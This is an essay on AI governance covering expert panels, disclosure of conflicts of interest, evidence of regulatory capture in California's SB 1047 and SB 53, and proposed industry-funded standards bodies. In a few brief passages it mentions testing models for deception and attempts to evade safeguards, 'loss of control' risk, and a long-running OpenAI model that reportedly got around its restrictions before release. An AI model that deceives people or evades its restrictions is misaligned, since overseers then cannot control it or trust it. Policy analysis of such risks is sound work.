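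Governments left the AI panel to write its own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions, with a first report due within five months of its appointment. Oweke contrasts this with the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, where a plenary of member states sets those rules. On the day the AI panel's members were appointed, Britain asked them to agree on operating procedures and publish them. In June it was still asking whether they would publish their method.

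The panel's July report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose parent group appeared under industry on the Bletchley list. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report did not state amounts or conditions, separate cash from help in kind, or include declarations of members' interests. They wrote that "this is not evidence of capture", but said it was why they wanted itemised disclosure. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, added a note that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

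The missing amounts matter because the panel has no secure income. The resolution required Guterres to support it from existing resources, at a time when the UN was running out of money. When asked how he would pay for it, Guterres said there would be many ways to find funding for a purpose of global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). In June, Bengio asked governments to contribute to further in-person meetings. If one donor covers most of the cost, the panel might find it awkward to criticise that donor, whereas four equal donors would each have less influence. Publishing the four amounts would show which case is closer to the truth.

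Tucker and colleagues also worried about influence from states and from the UN itself, and the panel has a better answer to this concern. According to the UN's FAQ, the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line. The UN also says that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration. However, the digital technology office that reviewed the applicants now coordinates the secretariat and raises its money. Tucker and colleagues propose clearly separating that office from the scientific work and setting up a common fund, so that no single donor pays for a particular piece of the work.

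### The Byline Times investigation

In September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

Ties of that kind are on the public record. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who had led an early round of investment in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But taking money from these donors is different from being paid by Anthropic or OpenAI. Both donors have also funded much research that warns of catastrophe from AI, so a scientist who wanted to please them could as easily exaggerate the danger of a company's models as play it down.

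Donor funding is more likely to affect the choice of subjects. Donors who care most about extreme risks support scientists who study them, and those scientists become prominent enough to lead panels. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN report's priorities resembled the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, and asked only that the panel explain how it had ranked its topics.

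The UN's acknowledgement may also mean less than it seems. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies if necessary, including recusal, where a member stays out of a discussion. An official who confirms that there were conflicts may therefore be describing interests that the UN had already dealt with. Kahl cites the panel as an example of handling conflicts well, while Tucker and colleagues treat it as a warning. Both can be right, because Kahl is judging whether somebody checked the declarations and Tucker and colleagues are judging whether outsiders can see the result.

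Kahl is mainly concerned that nobody checks how one expert's various roles fit together. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. In Britain he sits on the advisory board of a research programme that awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756. A minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing individual grants. That separation is important, but the minister did not say what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

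Bengio's expertise is a good reason for each appointment, but together the appointments make the advice less varied, as METR's several roles also do. Ressa told governments that the UN panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks, so agreement between the two reports is weak evidence that either is right.

Publishing declarations of interests is feasible, since Bengio already has to make his public as a member of the EU's scientific panel. The UN panel he co-chairs requires him to disclose them only to the UN.

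### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The European Commission tried open admission when it drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. In July 2024 it invited developers, other businesses, copyright holders, academics and civil society organisations to apply, so a small charity could take part without knowing anyone in Brussels. Nearly 1,000 participants joined.

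Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, and the participants only commented on it. The Commission chose the chairs and vice-chairs, who were supposed to have no interests that could affect their impartiality. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The group that drafted the chapter on how companies should govern themselves included both a critic and a supporter of the developers' expertise. Its chair, Marietje Schaake, had signed the critical statement at Bletchley, and one of her vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, was the first author of the 2023 paper that proposed standards and possibly licences for frontier models.

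Taking part was free but took a lot of work. The chairs published the first draft of the code in mid-November 2024 and allowed two weeks for comments. The second came out on 19 December, with comments due in mid-January, and the third followed in March 2025. Keeping up was easier for a company whose policy department could give each draft to a lawyer and an engineer than for a charity whose only person working on AI had to put off other work to read it.

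The Commission invited companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI privileged access. The groups reported that other participants could do little more in the large online meetings than post questions and vote on them with emoji.

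The Commission had explained in advance that the chairs needed to hear from the developers in detail because the code was mainly addressed to them. It had also said that officials would share minutes of the workshops with all participants. By the third draft it had announced workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models as well. The chairs published the drafts with explanations of what they had changed and which questions remained open.

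This is a good answer for some parts of the code. If a draft requires a developer to repeat a test after every update, only the developer can say how long that takes, and it is hard to find out in a group of 1,000 people. As with the testing agreement at Bletchley, the answer works less well for deciding which risks to cover, because an equality body had as strong a claim to an hour with the chairs as a developer did. Minutes help, but a participant who reads them afterwards can't correct a mistaken claim during the meeting.

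### Invitation in Washington

Invitation played a larger part in the United States. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 guests in all. Of the 22 guests at the first forum, at least nine ran technology companies, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and two more, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, had previously run one.

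The rest included civil rights leaders, researchers and the heads of three trade unions or union federations. Organised labour was therefore represented at this American meeting, which is better remembered for its billionaires, but not at Bletchley. One of the researchers, Deborah Raji, signed the Bletchley statement seven weeks later.

Some senators disliked the format. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked why Congress should take advice from the country's biggest monopolists behind closed doors. Schumer's defenders could point out that people speak more frankly in private, and that many participants also published written statements. But those statements contain only what participants wanted the public to hear, and may leave out what they said in the meeting.

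In April 2024 the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced the 22 members of his department's AI Safety and Security Board, a formal body set up to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Thirteen were company executives, six came from civil rights groups, research institutes and universities, and three held public office. The executives included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum.

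Those last two make the 59% industry share more reasonable than it first appears. An airline that might install a faulty system has different interests from the company selling the system, and the airline knows things about aviation that OpenAI doesn't. However, Mayorkas chose no union leader, so nobody on the board represented the engineers and air traffic controllers who would have to work with the system. The board also depended heavily on the official who appointed it, and in January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees.

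### What American law means by balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups that advise US federal agencies. It requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. Agencies must also ensure that neither special interests nor the official who appoints the members has undue influence. Meetings are normally open, and the public can see the committee's records.

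A committee can be "fairly balanced" without having equal numbers from each group. One on aircraft noise might need several acoustic engineers and only one resident from beneath a flight path, because most of its work is technical. Agencies decide which points of view matter and explain their choice in a membership plan. A board with 13 executives among its 22 members could therefore satisfy the law if it advised on how infrastructure companies use AI, but it would be much harder to justify if it decided how much risk the public should bear.

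Courts rarely enforce the legal duty to balance a committee's membership, so an excluded group has little chance of winning a challenge. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by the campaign group Public Citizen to a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One judge thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought the word "balanced" was too vague for a court to apply, and the third dissented.

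The law also distinguishes between experts and representatives. An expert whom the government appoints for her own judgement usually counts as a temporary government employee and has to report her financial interests. A representative speaks for an industry or another group, so people already know she is partial, and she generally doesn't have to file a report. The distinction would be useful at the UN, where a Meta employee serves as an individual but readers may still wonder whether they are getting Meta's view.

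Neither American AI body was fully subject to these rules. The act doesn't apply to Congress, so Schumer could invite anyone. Mayorkas set up his board under a different law that allows the secretary to exempt advisory committees from the act, partly because the committees may discuss security secrets.

### Disclosure rules in other fields

Medicine and climate science have dealt with the same problem for longer. In medicine, many of the best experts on a drug have worked with the company that makes it. Tucker and colleagues compare three approaches. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in its reports. At the UN climate panel, a standing committee reviews experts' confidential declarations.

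Suppose a professor whose laboratory receives a large grant from Google joins a panel that assesses AI models. Under the medicines agency's approach, anyone could look up the grant, and the agency could restrict her role. Under the World Health Organization's approach, the report would disclose the grant, and the public could usually comment on her appointment before the meeting. Under the climate panel's approach, the committee would know about the grant and could act on it, but readers would have to trust the committee to do so.

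Keeping disclosure forms confidential may make scientists more willing to list a spouse's shares or an unannounced job offer. It may also help protect them from harassment, which climate scientists have faced for years. The climate panel distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions, and it handles strong opinions by putting people with different views on the same team. That approach would suit AI, where someone who has spent ten years warning about extinction shouldn't write the chapter alone, even though holding that view isn't corrupt.

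Public forms don't work by themselves either, because an official still has to read them and act on them. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled a decision to refuse a licence for a medicine, because an expert whom the medicines agency had consulted was also a lead investigator for a rival product. But the company that was refused the licence could prove the conflict, which is much harder when the forms are secret.

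Tucker and colleagues recommend the medicines agency's approach for the UN panel, along with a standing committee and recusal rules. The case for publishing members' declarations is stronger in AI than in climate science, because a few companies employ or fund so many of the experts and an assessment of a company's models can move its share price. The UN already has the declarations and could publish the financial and professional parts while keeping family details private. This would protect members about as well as secrecy does now.

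| Body | How it chooses members | Industry share | Disclosure of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Open call and state nominations, then a list from the Secretary-General and a vote by the General Assembly | 7 of 40 by main job | Required, but not published |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Open call by the Commission | Members should be independent of AI providers | Public declarations |
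| EU code of practice | Open admission for participants; the Commission picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs | No reliable figure for nearly 1,000 participants; model providers also had separate workshops | Chairs had to be free of interests that could affect their impartiality |
| US Senate AI Insight Forums | Invitation by senators | At least 11 current or former technology chiefs among 22 guests at the first | The advisory committee law does not cover Congress |
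| US Homeland Security AI board | Appointment by the secretary | 13 of 22 | The secretary could exempt the board from the advisory committee law |
| European Medicines Agency | Mostly nomination by national authorities | Current drug company employees cannot sit on its scientific committees | Public, searchable declarations |
| World Health Organization expert groups | Selection by the organisation's staff | Varies by group | Disclosed before meetings and in reports |
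| UN climate panel | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them | No fixed limit | Confidential, with review by a standing committee |

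## Whether reliance on industry expertise changes policy

Finding out whether reliance on industry expertise changes policy requires examining the policies themselves. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with people who might skew advice in a company's favour, but they can't show whether anyone has. An employee of an AI company can sit on a panel for three years and lose every argument, while a lobbyist who never joins one may get a clause deleted.

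### What would count as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard. They reserve the word "capture" for cases where an industry deliberately turns regulation against the public interest, and does so "consistently or repeatedly". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide three things:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that an opponent could show it to be wrong
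- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence of deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift

Showing that a company had a motive or gained from a rule doesn't prove regulatory capture, because regulated companies nearly always have a motive and almost every rule leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that it happened.

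By this standard, counting participants proves very little. Executives' dominance of the programme in Dublin gave them an opportunity to influence the Irish government, but it doesn't show what the government would have done without them. The same is true of developers' separate workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice. To show that the workshops mattered, somebody would have to compare the drafts from before and after them and find out who asked for each change. Thomas Metcalf's conditions for capture, such as companies knowing more than officials, are likewise reasons to look for capture but don't show that it has happened.

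The standard will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are much more common. But companies mostly talk to officials about AI in private, so capture may have occurred even when a critic can't prove it. The standard is especially hard to meet when an official has absorbed the industry's way of thinking, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would call that capture only if companies had deliberately spread those ideas for their own benefit and this had harmed the public.

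Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. The public is still better off with the rule when capture is weak, but would do better with no rule or a complete replacement when it is strong. An industry can capture a regulator to keep competitors out, but also to loosen rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Public-interest critics of the AI companies mostly fear looser rules, while open-research critics such as Jeremy Howard fear rules that exclude competitors.

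### What people close to policymaking report

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about American AI policy in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European or British think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The table lists the channels of influence that the interviewees named most often.

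| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying through meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or choosing which to release |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical skill or fame |
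| Media capture | 7 | Shaping coverage through sponsorship and personal ties |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Ball is similarly sceptical but adds that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

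The former congressional staffer gave the best account of how expertise itself can change a law. The staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and that a legislator who argues with them on those terms is like a civilian disputing statistics with the military. The staffer also observed that technical experts in congressional offices, some of whom companies fund, make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. That could mean that companies are protecting themselves, or that experts are talking legislators out of bad ideas.

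Interviews can reveal channels of influence that leave no public record, but 15 mentions of agenda-setting do not measure how often it changed a rule. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random. They also showed them a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some to name channels they would not have raised themselves. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest is, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation and widely agreeing only on preventing harm. Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that capture has occurred.

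### Comments on federal rules

Influence is easier to trace in American federal agencies, which generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. A researcher can compare the two versions and see whose requests the agency met. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

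Businesses may influence rules partly because they write better comments. Carpenter and other researchers studied more than 260,000 comments on financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. Companies worth over $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in their comments, and smaller companies about 100. For each additional legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of its words appeared in the final rule. An agency that adopts a well-drafted clause may have accepted a good argument, but if only rich organisations can afford lawyers who write such clauses, the agency will hear good arguments mainly from them.

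Business can also influence a rule outside the comment process. In 90 proceedings on toxic substances at the Environmental Protection Agency, regulated companies dominated both the informal meetings with officials and the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Many rules then go to the White House for review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 of them and found that a rule was more likely to change at this stage when only business groups had lobbied. They found no such effect when only public interest groups had lobbied.

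These studies support the claim that business influence changes rules, but they don't show that the changes harmed the public, because a company can also persuade an agency to correct a mistake.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) found that AI companies do not overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 federal agencies. They removed duplicates, attachments and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. An AI model extracted the sources that each comment cited. In a sample that the researchers had marked up by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the references, depending on their format.

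Companies cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as much research as companies, which mostly cited websites. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 companies.

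Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little evidence that AI companies overwhelm regulators with information. That conclusion is fair, but citation counts miss some of what companies know. A developer that explains how its own tests work may cite nothing and still give the agency more information than a long list of papers would. Companies can also share information in private meetings and congressional hearings, or leave the legal work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. If legal citations help commenters influence AI rules, as they seem to have done with financial rules, the trade associations' comments deserve the closest attention.

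The study didn't measure what regulators adopted, and for many of the 40 files it couldn't have, because the agencies have not yet issued a rule. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which suggests caution about treating an agency's attention to a comment as a sign of influence. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, partly to have a record that would stand up in court. This is compatible with the older finding about business influence, since an agency can reject most comments and still make most of its changes for companies.

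### SB 1047: bargaining in the open

California's two frontier AI bills allow a closer look at whether companies' input changed policy, because successive drafts survive and some of the companies' letters are public. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' yearly compliance reports.

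In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener narrowed it, cut requirements that the company considered burdensome, and stopped prescribing precautions that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Developers would instead write their own safety plans and face penalties if harm occurred. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected more broadly, writing to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's technological lead.

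Wiener announced many amendments on 15 August. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and as a lawyer for a group that backed the bill, he had reason to present them as sensible improvements. Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division, gave its main duties to an existing agency, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and could settle the details of their tests before release instead of before training.

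The link between the changes and the companies is unusually clear, because Wiener acknowledged that many of them addressed concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. But he also made parts of the bill stricter. Developers would now have to publish their safety plans, with redactions, whereas the earlier text only required them to send the plans to the state. Auditors would face binding rules and penalties for lying.

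The amendments did not give Anthropic everything it wanted. Anthropic (2024) still objected that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, that companies had too little time to report incidents, and that whistleblower protections were too broad. It also objected to the state's new power to set binding requirements for auditors, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. Even so, it came to support the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against it, according to The Signal (2024). The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

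AI companies disagreed about the bill. Wiener accepted enough of one company's requests to win its cautious support, but three larger or better-known companies still wanted no bill at all, and the bill did not become law.

### SB 53: bargaining in private

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. One was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, their June 2025 report nevertheless recommended most of the policies Newsom had rejected, but did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. The bill required large developers to publish and follow their safety policies, but did not make them liable for harm.

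In July the bill still required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these as a way to carry out the experts' recommendation on third-party assessment. Weeks before the final vote, legislators removed the audits and raised the annual revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

In the first week of September, legislators also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. Earlier drafts had covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1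 million. Newsom signed the law on 29 September.

The best evidence about why the whistleblower clause changed comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider what the companies might lose if insiders revealed trade secrets. Gandhi thought they had a point, because broad protection could encourage people to misuse it.

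Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group for AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. His office declined to name those involved, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld his correspondence.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
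| SB 1047: regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Main duties go to an existing agency | Anthropic had objected to the division |
| SB 1047: penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for harm or imminent risk | Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm |
| SB 1047: test plans | Fixed before training | Recorded before release | Calvin: developers cannot specify every test in advance |
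| SB 1047: safety plans | Sent to the state | Published with redactions | Calvin: the state body that was to receive them no longer existed |
| SB 53: audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Not documented |
| SB 53: whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and board members | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Gandhi: companies feared losing trade secrets and bad publicity |
| SB 53: fine for catastrophic incidents | $10 million | $1 million | Not documented |

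The evidence on SB 53 seems to meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss set only in part. The experts' report is a reasonable measure of the public interest, since Newsom chose the group and it included an opponent of the earlier bill. On audits and whistleblowers, the law moved away from the report and towards what companies would prefer. There is testimony that companies asked for a change to the whistleblower clause, although no document shows that their request produced the final wording. There is no such testimony about the audits.

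This is good evidence that companies influenced one clause and weaker evidence that they influenced the rest. It does not prove capture, which would require a repeated pattern. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because Californians are probably still better off with SB 53 than with no law.

### Pressure, persuasion and growth

A law can match what an industry wants because companies pressured officials, because companies gave officials good evidence, or because officials wanted the industry to grow and would have written much the same law without being asked.

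The industry was able to put financial pressure on politicians. Shortly before legislators removed the audits, two new political funds began raising money to oppose AI regulation, one set up by Meta and the other backed by Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Jim Steyer, founder of the campaign group Common Sense Media, thought Newsom's decision would come down to his need for the industry's money. Newsom signed the bill anyway, but by then it was much weaker. None of this shows that any legislator changed a vote or a clause out of fear of these funds.

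Persuasion best explains the change to test plans in SB 1047. Developers often can't say before training which tests a model will need, as OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model later showed. A legislator with no interest in pleasing the companies could have accepted that argument. But persuasion doesn't explain well what happened to the audits and the whistleblower clause, because the independent experts Newsom consulted recommended outside assessment and broad protection. The companies may have had a good answer to the experts, but they didn't make it public.

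Governments' own wish for growth probably explains much of the change in policy. Newsom justified his veto of SB 1047 by saying that the bill would stifle innovation. Zoe Lofgren, a Californian Democrat in the US Congress, warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state, according to CoinGeek. California was home to 35 of the 50 leading AI companies. A politician can worry about losing them without being lobbied, but companies can also threaten to leave, which makes the wish for growth hard to separate from industry pressure. The wish for growth explains the loss of the audits better than it explains the change to the whistleblower clause, because letting contractors report dangers would put little burden on a company unless there were dangers to report.

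In 2025, OpenAI and the fund that Brockman backed lobbied New York Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the state's AI safety bill into line with California's SB 53. San Francisco Public Press cites reporting that Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from the California law. A specific request followed by matching text is much better evidence of influence than a seat on a panel. It still doesn't show why Hochul agreed, because she might have wanted the same rules as California to make things easier for business. The bill's sponsors rejected the full replacement and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability.

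### When companies wanted more regulation

The explanations must also account for cases where a company wanted stricter rules than the government did. Anthropic preferred the amended SB 1047 to no law, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic also supported SB 53, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws. In 2026 David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for a federal approval process. These disagreements fit better with a government that wants growth, or that listens to other companies, than with one that simply does what the leading developers ask.

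But a company that supports a rule is not always asking for a heavier burden. SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to publish documents that most of them already published, if inconsistently. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that big companies like to see their existing practices written into law because it costs them little and obliges rivals to do the same. The approval process that Sacks opposed might also have protected the companies from lawsuits in return for the extra scrutiny. Another interviewee thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Support for a rule that would cost a company a lot and gain it nothing would be better evidence of sincerity than support for SB 53.

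Better records, such as dated drafts, meeting diaries and letters, would help most in telling pressure, persuasion and growth apart. If officials weakened a clause before any company asked, that would suggest growth. If they changed it after a company produced evidence that independent experts accepted, that would suggest persuasion. A late change that contradicted the experts and followed a private threat or a promise of money would suggest pressure. California has at least some of these records for SB 53, and the legal exemption that the Senate Rules Committee cited allows the state to withhold them but doesn't require it to.

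## The industry-funded standards bodies proposed in 2026

California's legislators could refuse AI companies' requests, though they often agreed to them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the companies pay for a new body to test their models, which might later keep a failing model off the American market. Other executives, the White House and policy researchers had their own plans. The plans differ mainly in how much power they leave with the companies.

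### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry pays for it and it sets and enforces rules for its members. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. FINRA charges them fees, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

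Two safeguards are supposed to stop brokers from running FINRA for their own benefit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, FINRA's public governors must outnumber the industry's representatives, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably cannot lawfully use that much government power on its own.

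FINRA differs from the body Hassabis has in mind. It regulates how firms and their staff behave, but it does not test every investment before a broker may sell it. A body that examined each new AI model would be more like a drug or aircraft regulator.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, and a broker that left would have to stop dealing with the public. If six AI companies paid equal shares of a voluntary body's costs, any one of them could cut its budget by a sixth by leaving.

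### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a federally overseen Standards Body. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He did not say how many seats they would have or include a rule like the one that gives FINRA's public governors a majority. He also did not mention consumers or workers.

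Most of the money would probably come from industry because, according to Hassabis, the body would need a lot of it to attract "world-class technical talent" and buy computing power for large-scale tests.

The Standards Body would first choose benchmarks, or tests of ability. Any model that scored above set thresholds would count as a frontier model, and less capable models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. This rule is based on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into training it, so it avoids the fault that Ball found in many AI laws.

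Developers would share each new frontier model for review "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to evade its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the testing method had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough.

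The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the companies. Once it had enough expertise, it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to do well on them. Hassabis therefore accepts that the companies now have most of the expertise and that somebody else ought to acquire it. The risk is that, long after the body stops needing the companies' help, the early tests will still determine which dangers it looks for.

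Hassabis wrote that the review would start "up to" 30 days before release, which makes 30 days the maximum, though Kahn describes it as the minimum. A developer could hand over a model a week before launch and still comply. A week may be too short to test an agent that works for days at a time, especially if testers have to repeat each run. The review would also miss problems that occur inside a company before release, which is when OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions.

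Near the end of his essay, Hassabis writes that questions about how people will make a living, what values they want to live by and where they will find meaning "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But he treats the testing of models as a technical matter for the best scientists.

But a test needs a pass mark. Suppose testers find that a model makes a trained biologist twice as fast at designing both vaccines and pathogens. Scientists can measure the increase, but somebody has to decide whether the faster vaccines are worth the danger. In Hassabis's plan the Standards Body would make that decision, so by his own principle its board should include people who are not technologists.

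### What Amodei and Altman asked for

A month earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and took the Federal Aviation Administration as his example. Models above a computing threshold would have to undergo tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

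Amodei would let private organisations do the testing instead of a federal agency, provided the government authorises and inspects them. This is close to Ball's scheme of private regulators, but Ball would make participation voluntary for developers, while Amodei would make testing compulsory and give the state the final decision.

Amodei's proposal also departs from his 2024 letter, in which he warned California against legislating too prescriptively and too early. He now writes that the risks have become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency laws, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies will always call the science too immature for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) still expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei's computing threshold would also have the weakness Ball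 described.

The American government has already intervened without such a law. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its model Fable, the first order of its kind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Amodei wants to limit the power to block models to his four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law could restrain officials as well as companies, which matters when a president has threatened developers with prosecution.

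Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put more weight on agreement between countries. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, he promised that his company would slow down and asked for common standards within and between countries, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. The day before Altman's speech, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight.

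Kahn points out that compulsory US testing would cover foreign companies that want American customers, and might become the world's standard in practice, much as many countries rely on American decisions about drugs. It would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army. International standards would address that gap only if somebody enforced them, and Altman's call was much less specific than Amodei's about who could stop a release.

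### A stalled government plan

Hassabis's idea quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, who has generally opposed AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would supervise the new body. One reason, according to Kahn, is that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

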